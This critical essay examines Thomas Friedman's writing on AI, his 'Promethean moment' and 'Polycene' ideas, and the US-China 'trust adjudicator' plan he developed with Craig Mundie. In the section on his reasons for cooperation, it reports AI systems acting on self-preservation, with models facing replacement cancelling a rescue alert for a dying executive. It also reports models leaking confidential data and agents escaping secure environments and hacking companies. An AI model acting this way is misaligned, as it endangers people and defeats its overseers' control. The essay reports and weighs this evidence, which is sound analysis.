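# Thomas L. Friedman on AI's "Promethean moment" and US-China AI cooperation

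## Who is Thomas Friedman, and how did he write about technology before ChatGPT?

Thomas L. Friedman (born 1953) is an American journalist who writes a foreign affairs column for The New York Times. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he called generative AI (software that produces text, images or code, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT) a "Promethean moment". He uses the term for a time when new tools or ways of thinking are so different that nearly everything must change with them. Since 2025 he has urged the United States and China to keep competing over AI while jointly limiting its dangers.

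Friedman, who is not an engineer or AI researcher, has written about technology as a force in world politics since the late 1990s. By 2016 he had a general theory of how technology changes societies, and much of that theory reappears in his current writing about AI.

### Career and method

Friedman covered the Middle East before he wrote about technology. After a master's degree in Middle Eastern studies at Oxford, he joined the news agency United Press International, which sent him to Beirut in 1979. The New York Times hired him in 1981 and sent him back to Beirut the next year, then to Jerusalem from 1984 to 1988. His reporting from Lebanon and Israel won two Pulitzer Prizes. He then covered the State Department and the White House, and became the paper's foreign affairs columnist in 1995. His commentary on terrorism won a third Pulitzer in 2002.

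In *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), Friedman describes himself as an explanatory journalist, "a translator from English to English". He explains his method through advice to Ayele Bojia, a parking attendant in Maryland who blogged about Ethiopian politics and wanted to write better columns. Friedman says a column combines the writer's values, a working theory of the biggest forces in the world, and some knowledge of how people and cultures react to those forces. He calls the theory "the Machine", acknowledging the investor Ray Dalio, and thinks a columnist without such a theory will push events the wrong way or fail to move them at all.

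Friedman gathers his material mostly by talking to people. He books breakfasts with officials, analysts and diplomats, and he insists that a conversation with another human being "is also data". In London in November 2024, he credited his survival as a reporter to listening and said he had got stories wrong because he was talking when he should have been listening, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He turns these conversations into a thesis about an era and gives it a name. This is a good way to connect fields that specialists keep apart, but it also means that the same people often supply both the idea and the evidence for it, and many of them run companies with a stake in his conclusions.

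The title of *The World Is Flat* (2005) came from a remark by Nandan Nilekani, then chief executive of the Indian software company Infosys, that technology was levelling the playing field. After visiting Bangalore in India and Dalian in China, Friedman concluded that cheap computers, fibre-optic cable and shared software now let people there compete directly for work that Americans had done. He fitted this into a history of globalization in three stages. Countries drove the first, which ran from 1492 to around 1800, according to a blog post summarizing the book (Lilly, 2005). Companies drove the second. In the third, from about 2000, individuals could compete and collaborate across borders on their own.

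### The age of accelerations

*Thank You for Being Late* is the more important book for understanding Friedman's views on AI. In it, he mainly argues that three forces are speeding up at once and reinforcing one another, which he calls the "age of accelerations". He explained these forces to a New York audience in January 2017, in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Thank You for Being Late* (2017).

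Moore's Law stands for computing power. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Friedman uses the later figure of 24 months and says the interval had since stretched to nearly 30. "The Market" is his shorthand for globalization, by which he means digital flows such as online payments, social networks and internet courses. He thinks container shipping, the older kind of globalization, is in decline. "Mother Nature" covers climate change, biodiversity loss and population growth.

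Micklethwait more or less concedes that the list is unsurprising in *Friedman says it's going to be okay*, his 2016 review of the book for The New York Times, but he admired the account of how the forces interact. In Niger, for example, a warming climate wrecks crops while technology keeps more children alive, so the population is on course to grow from 19 million to 72 million by 2050, with many people going hungry.

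Friedman dates the technological turning point to about 2007. Apple launched the iPhone that January, and Android, the Kindle, Airbnb and Hadoop appeared around the same time. Hadoop is free software that made "big data" practical by letting very many computers work as one. IBM began building Watson, a question-answering computer. Intel put non-silicon materials into its transistors, which kept Moore's Law going. The cost of sequencing a human genome, $100 million in 2001, fell sharply, and by 2015 it was below $1,200, according to VentureBeat's *New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman tells us how to live*.

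The items on this list share an underlying mechanism. A computer combines processing, storage, software, networking and sensors, and each had been improving exponentially for years. Friedman argues that around 2007 the five merged into what the industry calls the cloud, computing power that anyone can rent over the internet. He prefers "supernova" because he thinks "cloud" sounds too soft for such a large release of energy. It increased the power of individuals and machines, the speed at which ideas spread, and humanity's collective effect on the planet.

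The dates are less exact than the talk suggested. An editor's note in the Carnegie Council transcript corrects them to "in and around 2007". Friedman wrote in a November 2016 column, quoted in Political Wire's *It All Started In 2007* (2016), that Facebook opened to the general public in late 2006. Google also bought YouTube in 2006, and GitHub, the library of shared code that he also dates to 2007, opened to the public in 2008. In Memex's *What's in a year?*, the writer John Naughton suspected that the iPhone was the main and perhaps the only reason to single out 2007.

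None of this rules out a cluster of innovations around 2007. But someone could also draw up an impressive list for the mid-1990s, starting with the Mosaic web browser in 1993. To argue that 2007 was possibly the greatest technological turning point since Gutenberg, Friedman needs a reason to rank its list higher. His best candidate is the merging of the five components, which happened over several years.

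Friedman also argues that just as technology took off, the financial crisis of 2008 "completely froze" the political reform and regulation that should have accompanied it, and many people fell into the gap. The claim would explain a good deal about the politics of 2016, but it needs more support than he gives it. The reviewer in New Statesman's *New Times* complained that the book mentions the recession only in passing.

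### Does technology outrun people's ability to adapt?

The claim most relevant to AI comes from Astro Teller, who ran Google's research laboratory X. Teller drew Friedman a graph in which the line for human adaptability rises slowly and steadily, while the line for technology curves upward and has now crossed above it. WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman*, a report on a talk Friedman gave about the book, describes the graph and Teller's remedy, which is to tilt the adaptability line upward by "learning faster and governing smarter".

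Teller put rough numbers on the problem, in a passage that service-science.info's *Book* reproduces. In his example, society takes ten to fifteen years to understand a new technology and write laws for it, while the technology comes and goes in five to seven. At those rates, the technology turns over about one and a half to three times before the law arrives.

To show that this is happening, one would need a measure of technological change that means the same thing in 1930 and in 2016. One would also need a measure of adaptation, such as the years between a product's first sale and the first law that deals with it, or the time a displaced worker needs to find comparable work. A gap between the two would prove little by itself, since law has trailed invention for a long time. The gap would have to widen over the decades.

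Friedman has solid figures for the technology, or at least for its ingredients (chips, data costs and genome sequencing), but they need careful reading. Doubling every 24 months is growth of about 41 percent a year, and doubling every 30 months is about 32 percent, so on his own numbers the proportional pace was slowing. Each year still adds more computing power than the one before, which is what he means by acceleration. But doubling the number of components on a chip does not double its effect on daily life.

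Friedman's evidence on adaptation is Teller's sketch, and Teller introduces his numbers with an "if." Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* pointed out that nobody had defined the quantities on the sketch. The article is abusive in tone, and its writer admitted he had not read the book, but it does give data. About 8 percent of Americans had a television in 1950, and 59 percent of households had one by 1954. Refrigerators went from 8 percent of households in 1930 to roughly 44 percent by the end of the decade, despite the Depression. The writer could think of no consumer technology that had made a comparable jump between 2012 and 2016.

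Those figures weaken the claim that the 2010s were uniquely fast. They matter less to the point about institutions, because how quickly families buy televisions has little to do with whether schools and legislatures keep up. A more serious weakness seems to be that Teller's arithmetic treats a technology as gone once a newer version replaces it, even though the legal problem often remains. Phones change every year, but a decent privacy law written for one model would still cover the next. The lag is plausible, as parliaments' attempts to regulate social media suggest, but the book offers examples of it rather than measurements.

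Friedman agreed with Teller in ruling out slowing technology down, which left faster adaptation. His examples of it come mostly from companies. The telephone company AT&T told employees which skills they lacked and offered them up to $8,500 a year for courses, provided they studied in their own time. Employees who didn't want to do this could take severance. When Friedman described the scheme to the Carnegie Council audience, he did not say how many people finished the courses or got a better job as a result.

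Reviewers liked this half of the book less. Micklethwait found the explanation more convincing than the reassurance. *Thomas Friedman's Latest Book Is a Tour Through His Troubled, Neoliberal Mind*, a review published by In These Times, accepted Friedman's account of acceleration but described his remedy as "stunningly obtuse" because it calls for workers to rebuild their lives around whatever businesses decide to do next.

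### AI as an assistant

Friedman's 2016 book already included a chapter on AI, "Turning AI into IA". IA stands for intelligent assistance, intelligent assistants and intelligent algorithms, all meant to help people keep up. In one example, sensors in six buildings at the chipmaker Qualcomm reported every broken tap and light left on to the janitors' tablets, along with repair instructions. The janitors became maintenance technicians who also gave tours to visitors. In another, the free teaching website Khan Academy used students' test results to give each one practice on what they had got wrong. Friedman wrote that robots would take all the jobs only if people let them. He expected growth in work that combines technical skill with human empathy, which he called "STEMpathy".

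Friedman thought machines had crossed a line in February 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions on the quiz show Jeopardy! and solved a pun about horseshoes faster than they could. But he thought the danger came from people. He argued that the same tools that might let humanity feed and house everyone could soon let one person kill everyone, and that they were spreading through a cyberspace where "we are all connected but no one is in charge". As a remedy, he wanted people to learn the Golden Rule in strong families and healthy communities, and then extend it to the whole world. His fear of what one person could do with such tools anticipates the later dispute over open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

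He had much less to say about machines that go wrong by themselves. In the 2017 talk, he came closest when he answered a question about the news media by complaining that companies were leaving moral judgments to algorithms. YouTube's algorithm had placed beer advertisements on Islamic State videos, and Uber's had raised fares as people tried to flee central Sydney during an attack. Nobody at either company had chosen these results. They are small instances of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value.

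Craig Mundie did the most to change Friedman's thinking on this. Mundie joined Microsoft in 1992 and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer, according to Hachette Book Group's *Craig Mundie*. He later wrote *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI and humanity, with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He also co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue with China on AI, according to Planet Word's *Craig Mundie*. Track II talks are held between people who do not officially represent their governments.

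Friedman and Mundie have known each other for about 25 years, according to Stanford University's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). Friedman dedicated the 2016 book to sixteen "teacher-friends," including Mundie, and now calls him his tutor on AI. Mundie still advises Microsoft and invests in young AI companies, which is one reason critics have questioned how heavily Friedman relies on him.

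Another of Friedman's long-standing conversation partners is James Manyika, who recorded dialogues with him while chairing the research institute of the consulting firm McKinsey. They discussed AI's effects on work and incomes, as well as "complex adaptive coalitions", Friedman's term for business, government, educators and civic groups working together on a problem that none can solve alone. By 2022 Manyika was a senior vice president at Google, and shortly before ChatGPT's release he invited Friedman to the company's new campus to talk about AI.

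Manyika (2022) published *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI*, his summary of their discussion, on 15 November, fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He reported that "we" considered the present an inflection point like the printing press or the industrial revolution, and that Friedman saw getting technology right as a task for the whole of society. The wording is Manyika's, and he had a product to promote. Google also cut the recording into clips, and the listing in cotalks.dev's *Dialogues on Technology and Society* includes one titled "Is this our Promethean moment?" The title alone doesn't show whether Friedman used the phrase that day or Google added it after his column had made it familiar.

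Even with that doubt, the summary is good evidence that Friedman thought AI was historically important before ChatGPT, because he was already comparing it to the printing press. But he had made the same comparison for the iPhone, Hadoop and the cloud six years earlier.

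## Why did he call generative AI a "Promethean moment", and has the claim held up?

In March 2023, Friedman watched a demonstration of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The New York Times published his column about it on 21 March as "Our New Promethean Moment", after Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. Friedman had already been comparing new technology to the printing press for more than six years.

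### The demonstration

Craig Mundie, an early tester of GPT-4, was preparing to brief his fellow board members at Planet Word, a museum of language that Friedman's wife founded. In *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future*, Friedman (2023) recalls that Mundie asked the model to describe the museum in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic and Mandarin. Mundie then asked for a Shakespearean sonnet and a poem whose lines begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Each answer took seconds, and Friedman "could barely sleep that night".

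This is weak evidence for a turning point in history. Mundie chose the tasks, and he had already told Friedman that he was about to see "mankind's greatest invention to date". Friedman doesn't mention anyone checking the Mandarin, and one line of the verse he prints makes no sense ("Curious minds Planet flock to Word's embrace"). He saw a program move between languages and verse forms on request, which was impressive but fell far short of showing a new era in government or war.

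Friedman cites AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Decades of experiments had established about 194,000 of these shapes. In 2022 the AlphaFold database grew to more than 200 million predictions, roughly a thousand times as many. Friedman wrote that a human who did this would deserve a Nobel Prize, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the prize in chemistry. This passage has held up better than any other in the column. But AlphaFold is a specialized system, trained on the structures that those decades of experiments produced. Friedman calls both AlphaFold and ChatGPT "meta technologies", tools that help people make discoveries in nearly every field, though for ChatGPT this was still a forecast in March 2023.

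### What counts as a Promethean moment?

Friedman defines a Promethean moment as the arrival of tools, ways of thinking or energy sources so far ahead of what came before that "you can't just change one thing, you have to change everything". He uses "everything" to mean how people create, compete, collaborate, work, learn and govern, and how they cheat, commit crimes and fight wars. He names five earlier cases from the past 600 years: the printing press, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions counted as one, nuclear power, and personal computing with the internet.

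Nuclear power fits awkwardly on that list. It transformed war and diplomacy, but most people in 1970 learned, worked and created much as they would have without it. If it qualifies, a technology can be Promethean by deeply changing two or three of the things Friedman names, and the word "everything" is an exaggeration. The list has no separate entry for 2007, which he had ranked as possibly the greatest turning point since Gutenberg. That year presumably falls under computing and the internet.

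He also says that the present moment comes from a "technology supercycle" of sensing, digitizing, processing, learning, sharing and acting, not from a single invention. Companies are building this cycle into cars, fridges and fighter jets. Such a broad claim is safer but less informative, because he could have pointed to other technologies if chatbots had disappointed.

Friedman warns that AI is "dual use" and can be "a tool or a weapon". The environmental writer Bill McKibben soon quoted that phrase in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* as an example of glib commentary. The criticism is fair, because the phrase applies equally to a kitchen knife. The column's comparison with nuclear energy is more useful. Governments developed nuclear energy and then built controls that kept it from most bad actors, "not perfectly but not bad", whereas private companies are developing AI for profit.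 Governments would therefore have to restrain a technology that they don't own and that many officials don't understand well.

His answer is the complex adaptive coalition, which by 2023 included business, government, social entrepreneurs, educators, and "competing superpowers and moral philosophers". He later added organized labour. His September 2025 plan for American and Chinese cooperation developed from the inclusion of superpowers. He has never explained how such a coalition would reach a decision when its members want different things, a problem usually handled by elections and courts.

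### Two Pandora's boxes

Six weeks later he turned to the next part of the myth, in which Zeus punishes the theft of fire by sending Pandora, who releases all kinds of trouble into the world. In *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*, Friedman (2023) says one box is AI and the other is climate change. He pairs them because he thinks humans have taken over a "godlike" power in each case. Variations in the Earth's orbit used to move the planet between climate epochs, and evolution used to be the only source of general intelligence. He also hopes AI will help with climate change by speeding up work on batteries, new materials, fusion and safer nuclear reactors.

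Friedman's parallel between AI and climate change fails because people understand the climate danger much better. He says we are lifting both lids "without any idea of what could come flying out". That is wrong about the climate, as his own account of lost seasons and failing farms suggests. Scientists know which gases warm the planet and roughly by how much, and the long argument has been about who should pay to cut them. With AI, experts still disagree about the danger itself. Emissions also come from billions of people heating homes and driving to work, while a small number of companies train the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted to act on AI would at least know where to start.

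Critics attacked the idea of AI as a rescuer. Magee (2023), in *Can AI Part The Red Sea?*, blamed the state of the planet on greed and willful ignorance, not a lack of science. He pointed out that Americans spend $16 billion a year on bottled water while public water systems, which by his figures return three dollars for every dollar invested, struggle to find money. McKibben argued that engineers had already made solar and wind power, with batteries to store it, the cheapest power on earth, and that the remaining task was to deploy it quickly. Both are right that politics is a major obstacle. But McKibben's example also supports Friedman, because cheap solar panels were themselves a technical advance, and they made climate policy much easier to win support for. Friedman doesn't expect technology to be enough either, and he writes that without an ethic of conservation, people may feel entitled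 to drive through the rainforest because their Hummer is electric.

Friedman draws a warning about timing from social media. He quotes Dov Seidman, who advises companies on ethics and sits on Planet Word's board, as saying that people first failed to imagine what social networks could do, then failed to respond once billions were using them. The second failure would seem to me the more serious one for AI if the two cases were more alike. Legislators had years to act on harms that newspapers were reporting every week, so it isn't clear that more imagination would have helped.

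Social networks also do their damage through huge numbers of users, which leaves time to notice it. By contrast, Friedman worries about what the Islamic State group might do with an AI model's code, which would take only one small group and one download.

Friedman acknowledges that the possible responses conflict. Someone who fears losing to China will want faster innovation, while someone who wants AI in everyone's hands may publish the code, which terrorists could then use. People worried about discrimination and privacy will want rules now. Anyone who expects a superintelligence that sets its own goals will "want to stop it immediately", and he takes this danger seriously enough to cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. Friedman recommends "some regulation", introduced carefully and in steps, together with the Golden Rule,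 but doesn't say which of the competing aims he would give up.

The column's most important technical point comes from James Manyika of Google, who told Friedman that "the engineering is ahead of the science to some degree", meaning that the people who build large language models don't fully understand how they work or what they can do. Manyika added that a model could learn a surprising amount from a few examples of a rare language. When Friedman used a similar example in 2025, of AI "teaching itself" languages, the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that training data explained the ability, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*.

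Friedman has since become much less patient with the companies. In September 2026 he published a column that the Oman Observer carried as *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026). According to the summary printed with the Spanish version, *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA* (2026), the big American and Chinese AI companies are not being honest about how little they understand their own models. A Google executive had told him much the same thing on the record three years earlier.

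### Work, learning and empathy

Friedman's view of work predates ChatGPT. In May 2017 he told staff at a US government laboratory that people are good at inventing jobs nobody expected, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A conversation with Thomas Friedman*. His examples included Paint Nite, a business that pays artists to lead painting sessions in bars, and a woman he had met who tagged sharks for Twitter. He drew on Seidman's argument that work had moved from hands to heads and would now move to hearts, "the one thing machines do not and cannot ever have". He thought the best jobs would be the STEMpathy jobs he described in his 2016 book.

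Keeping such a job would take constant study. "So much more is on you," he says in Next Avenue's *How to Thrive in Today's Fast-Changing World*, adding that government can provide a safety net but "can't make you go to school". He again praises AT&T, which paid up to $30,000 of an employee's tuition over a career and gave those who retrained the first chance at new openings. At Oak Ridge he admitted that this plan doesn't suit the many "very good people" who want to do an honest day's work and go home, because they "aren't built that way". He had no separate plan for them beyond healthy communities.

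The claim about hearts is partly about what machines feel and partly a prediction about what they can do for people. No experiment can currently settle the first part, but researchers have tested the second. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read about other people's good and bad experiences and compared written replies from an AI with replies from humans, including trained crisis responders. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's.

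In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) gave 6,282 participants across nine studies AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. The researchers attributed some of the replies to a human and labelled others as AI. Participants found the replies attributed to a human more empathic and supportive.

So people value a reply partly because they believe a human wrote it, whatever the quality of the words. This supports Friedman more than the first study alone does, but it creates a problem for STEMpathy. Participants felt less empathy in a reply when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, so a nurse or teacher who relies on AI to write messages may seem less empathetic. Both teams studied written messages, which are a small part of nursing or teaching, and neither measured jobs or wages.

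An economic argument supports the same conclusion as the second study. *The End of Work*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that richer societies spend more on live music, personal trainers and other things with a "human touch". Families might therefore pay for human carers even if robots could do the work. Some would, but insurers and public hospitals often choose for patients, and they have budgets to meet. *The End of Work* also predicts political upheaval if millions of people become economically unnecessary, because work gives people dignity and status as well as pay.

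Friedman had grown less confident about jobs by May 2023, when he wrote that AI could already replace paralegals, researchers, financial advisers, translators and people in rote work, with lawyers and coders perhaps next. He called for new opportunities and safety nets. Seidman's argument had also changed, from a prediction to a rule that someone would have to enforce. In 2017 he argued that machines could never have hearts, but by 2023 he saw an "urgent imperative" that people use AI only to complement human qualities such as empathy and creativity.

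### The Polycene

By November 2025 Friedman wanted a name for the whole era, and during a conversation Mundie coined "Polycene", from the Greek for "many" and the ending geologists use for epochs. In *Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?*, Friedman argues that two-sided systems are giving way to many-sided ones. Countries pick different partners for different issues, supply chains cross many borders, and one environmental crisis sets off others. He credits the idea of such a "polycrisis" largely to Johan Rockström and Thomas Homer-Dixon, who study how climate shocks affect food prices, migration and politics.

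Friedman's column introduces AI as "polymathic artificial general intelligence", a machine that would master every field better than any human and reason across all of them. Mundie considers its arrival certain and only the timing unknown. Friedman does not discuss which jobs such a machine would leave to people.

Some of Friedman's comparisons are only verbal. He says chips have evolved "from binary to poly", meaning they now run thousands of small tasks at once instead of one after another. The shift to parallel processing was real and AI depends on it, but parallel chips still work in zeros and ones. He also defines the era's boundaries loosely. He says the post-Cold War period ended in the 2020s, yet he dates the key advance in chips to the early 2000s and measures the growth in migration from 1990.

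That December, Friedman and his fellow columnist David Brooks debated the idea in a New York Times podcast episode, *Tom Friedman Says We’re in a New Epoch. David Brooks Has Questions* (2025). In March 2026, Friedman told a Washington audience that AI was a "phase change" comparable to the printing press or the internet, according to Coffee With Ken's *AI, China, Globalization and America's Next Era* (2026).

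### Has AI changed everything?

*ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman*, a satire in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, reduced his signature idea to "vaguely defined things" happening ever faster. This is a fair criticism of his central sentence, "You have to change everything", which gives no date or amount, so almost any new product, law or crime could count as evidence for it. The Polycene has the same defect, since it is hard to think of an event that would show the world had become less "poly" than he says.

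Other claims in the 2023 columns were testable. Mundie predicted that language models would keep improving and would yield discoveries "that have never been attainable before across every domain". In mathematics he has been right to a degree that few people expected. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

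Friedman lost sleep over an alphabet poem, and on this evidence he had a better instinct for where the technology was heading than the people who laughed at him. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. Nobody has a comparable way to check a school reform or a peace agreement, and the claim about "every domain" remains a forecast.

The economic evidence is much weaker. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. They ran the surveys in 2023 and 2024,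 when the models were much less capable, so the result is stronger evidence against a sudden transformation of work than against a slow one.

Friedman could reply that this takes time. Factories needed decades to reorganize around electric motors, and they saw little benefit until they had. That defence is reasonable, but without a deadline it would excuse any result. A testable version would specify a date and a measurable outcome, such as US output per hour growing clearly faster between 2025 and 2035 than it did in the decade before ChatGPT. Tracking the employment and pay of translators and paralegals could similarly test his list of threatened occupations.

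McKibben's deeper objection was that none of this settles whether the change is worth having. He wrote that if ordinary science needed another generation or two to work out the shapes of all the proteins, some people would die for lack of a drug, but that this was a better bet than risking extinction. How much better depends on how likely extinction is, and for that he relied on reporting by the Times columnist Ezra Klein that ten percent of the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity. McKibben thought the ability to decide against building something "may be our highest calling", and he wanted to slow the work down.

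Sexton (2026) made a harsher version of the complaint in *The Tired Priests of Capitalism* in October 2026, about a video Friedman had recorded for the Times. Sexton argues that Friedman presents AI as inevitable and leaves the public to discuss only how to regulate it. This overlooks Friedman's May 2023 column, which included stopping as an option, though he mentioned it only briefly. He had already agreed with Astro Teller in 2016 that slowing technology down was impossible, and nearly all his remedies since then have been ways of living with it.

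## What does he want the United States and China to build together, and would it work?

Friedman's most detailed plan for living with AI is for the United States and China to agree on a common set of checks and build them into every AI product either country makes. He published it in September 2025, after discussing it for a year with Craig Mundie, who supplied most of the design. The plan makes most sense as a way for two countries that distrust each other to keep trading. It would do much less about terrorists or AI systems that act on their own, the dangers Friedman describes most vividly.

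### From a global coalition to a deal between two powers

Friedman published an early version of his proposal a week before the 2024 presidential election. In *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.*, Friedman (2024) endorsed Kamala Harris largely because he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive within about four years. He wrote that humans had become "Godlike" without agreeing on the Ten Commandments. He wanted the next president to lead a global coalition to govern AI and thought Donald Trump was unsuited to the job. Mundie contributed the technical idea that appears in every later version. In a passage that the Oman Observer reprinted, he said that people could not supervise machines that would outsmart them, so human values had to go "into every smart machine's DNA".

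Harris lost, and in March 2025 Friedman addressed his appeal to Trump and Xi Jinping. He was in Beijing for the China Development Forum, and he told the two presidents to meet "like, tomorrow" about AI and leave tariffs and Taiwan for later. In the column, reprinted as the Oman Observer's *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he says that American and Chinese collaboration on AI will matter as much to stability as Soviet-American arms control did from the 1970s. He ends by approvingly quoting the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the forum that people should build more trust among themselves before they build superintelligent machines. Friedman's own plan, however, relies on engineering to make up for trust the two governments lack.

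In April he published "I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America", about a research campus near Shanghai that the technology company Huawei had built in just over three years for up to 35,000 staff. He concluded that tariffs alone would not keep America competitive and that Chinese companies should build factories in the United States with American partners. The September plan likewise assumes that neither country can simply shut the other out.

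### Why he thinks they will have no choice

In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman expects AI to spread into everything from toasters to pacemakers, all constantly connected and collecting data. Every product would then have TikTok's problem. In 2020 Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business because the app gathered so much information about users and Beijing might exploit it. If cars and jet engines did the same, each country would refuse the other's goods. Friedman told a group of Chinese economists that he had dreamed of 2030, when America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce. Mundie makes the same argument in an interview with Starling Insights, saying that a country whose only answer to distrust is a ban is on a path to "autarky and isolationism".

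Some evidence already supports this. In January 2025 the US government barred Chinese software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. But governments and companies have also found arrangements short of a ban. Tesla has stored data from its Chinese cars in China since 2021. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of American users' data to a new venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. Local control of data is expensive and may not satisfy everyone, but it doesn't require Washington and Beijing to agree about ethics. In his soybean joke, Friedman also overlooks ordinary goods. His March column listed "your favorite chair" among connected products, but the two countries could presumably keep trading chairs and other goods that aren't connected.

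He proposes "co-opetition", a term business writers popularized in the 1990s for competing and cooperating at once. The two countries would race for better AI while sharing a mechanism to guard against the worst outcomes, such as autonomous systems escaping human control. He is no longer unusual in wanting this. Raimondo (2026) takes a similar position in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*. As Joe Biden's commerce secretary, she enforced limits on selling advanced chips to China.

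Friedman's other reason for cooperating is that AI is what he calls the first "quadruple-use" technology. A hammer is dual-use because its owner can use it to build a neighbour's house or to smash the house up. A robot's owner can likewise send it to mow his own lawn or to tear up the neighbour's. Friedman expects that the robot will soon be able to decide on its own to do either, which makes four uses.

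His evidence that a machine might choose harm comes from a 2025 test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers told models from several companies that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. In the scenario, the executive then collapsed in a server room with lethal heat and oxygen levels, and each model could cancel the rescue alert. More than half of the models cancelled it, despite instructions to cancel only false alarms.

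Friedman, who took this account from Bloomberg, doesn't mention that Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way (Fortune, 2025). The researchers had also created the conflict between the executive's plans and the model's goal. They tested the models at a single point in time, so the result can't support Friedman's statement that AI systems are "getting better at scheming against us".

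Melanie Mitchell went further and said that training data explained such stories of hidden agendas, according to The Decoder. She may well be right, since a model that has read many stories about ruthless computers might simply be continuing one. But the executive would still have died if someone had connected the model to a real alarm. Lawfare treated the study as "indicative" for a similar reason, and gave figures from another of its scenarios, in which models could leak confidential information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked it 4 percent of the time, while several other models did so 99 or 100 percent of the time. Differences that large suggest that developers have considerable control over the problem.

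By September 2026 there was also evidence from outside staged tests. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) refers to a run of news reports about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that had acted against instructions, broken out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. These reports support the idea of quadruple use much better than the rescue test did.

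### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI, because it acts too fast for human officials to oversee. Friedman compares older institutions to a dog trying to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange is a better model for regulating AI than he allows. For most of the trading day, computers halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. People chose that threshold and can change it. Mundie's plan also depends on people to write the rules that machines would enforce.

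The second principle is the "trust adjudicator", a referee inside every AI system that the participating countries build. It would check each action before the system carried it out, whether a person or the machine had started it. It would apply written law or, where no law covered the action, "doxa", which Friedman describes as universal principles such as honesty, fairness, respect for human life and the Golden Rule.

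Under the third principle, Washington and Beijing would set up three working groups, as they would for nuclear arms control. One would work out how to apply the adjudicator across different AI models, another would draft the laws, and a third would persuade other countries to join. Any country that wanted to trade or connect its AI with this "zone of trusted AI" would have to comply.

Friedman opens the column with an artificial hip that is the best in the world but is made by a Chinese company. Its Chinese AI constantly analyzes the patient's body to improve her movements. He would refuse the hip unless the United States and China had agreed on a common ethical design. He never shows how the adjudicator would handle the hip, and working through the example reveals several difficulties.

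Suppose the patient lives in Ohio and the hip's software is about to send a month of her walking data to the manufacturer in China. The adjudicator pauses the transfer and checks American law, because Friedman wants every AI to follow the rules of its host country. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of Americans' health data to China once they cover more than 10,000 people within a year, with exemptions for some medical research. One patient's data would be well under the limit, but the adjudicator would also need to count the other patients whose data had already been sent, which it couldn't do from inside a single implant. If the transfer would break the rule, the adjudicator refuses it without considering doxa.

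Suppose the software is set to exaggerate how far she walked this week to encourage her to keep exercising, and that no law forbids this. The adjudicator then applies doxa. Honesty counts against the message, but concern for her well-being counts in favour of it. Friedman doesn't rank the principles, so two carefully built adjudicators could reach opposite decisions.

The ethical referee would also have to give permission within a fraction of a second, because the hip must stiffen that quickly when the patient stumbles on the stairs, and a refusal could cause the fall. Engineers would have to approve a range of movements in advance and let the implant act freely within it, much as regulators approve a pacemaker before a surgeon fits it. The referee would therefore add little to ordinary safety testing for the hip's most important job.

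### Whose law, and who checks the referee?

Friedman says that neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. This makes the plan easier to sign, but it produces strange results for political speech. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a student in Shanghai asked an American-made assistant about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the adjudicator would have to block an honest answer, because honesty is part of doxa, which applies only where no law does. If the student put the question to a cousin in Chicago through an AI translator, the conversation would have two host countries, and the column includes no rule for that case.

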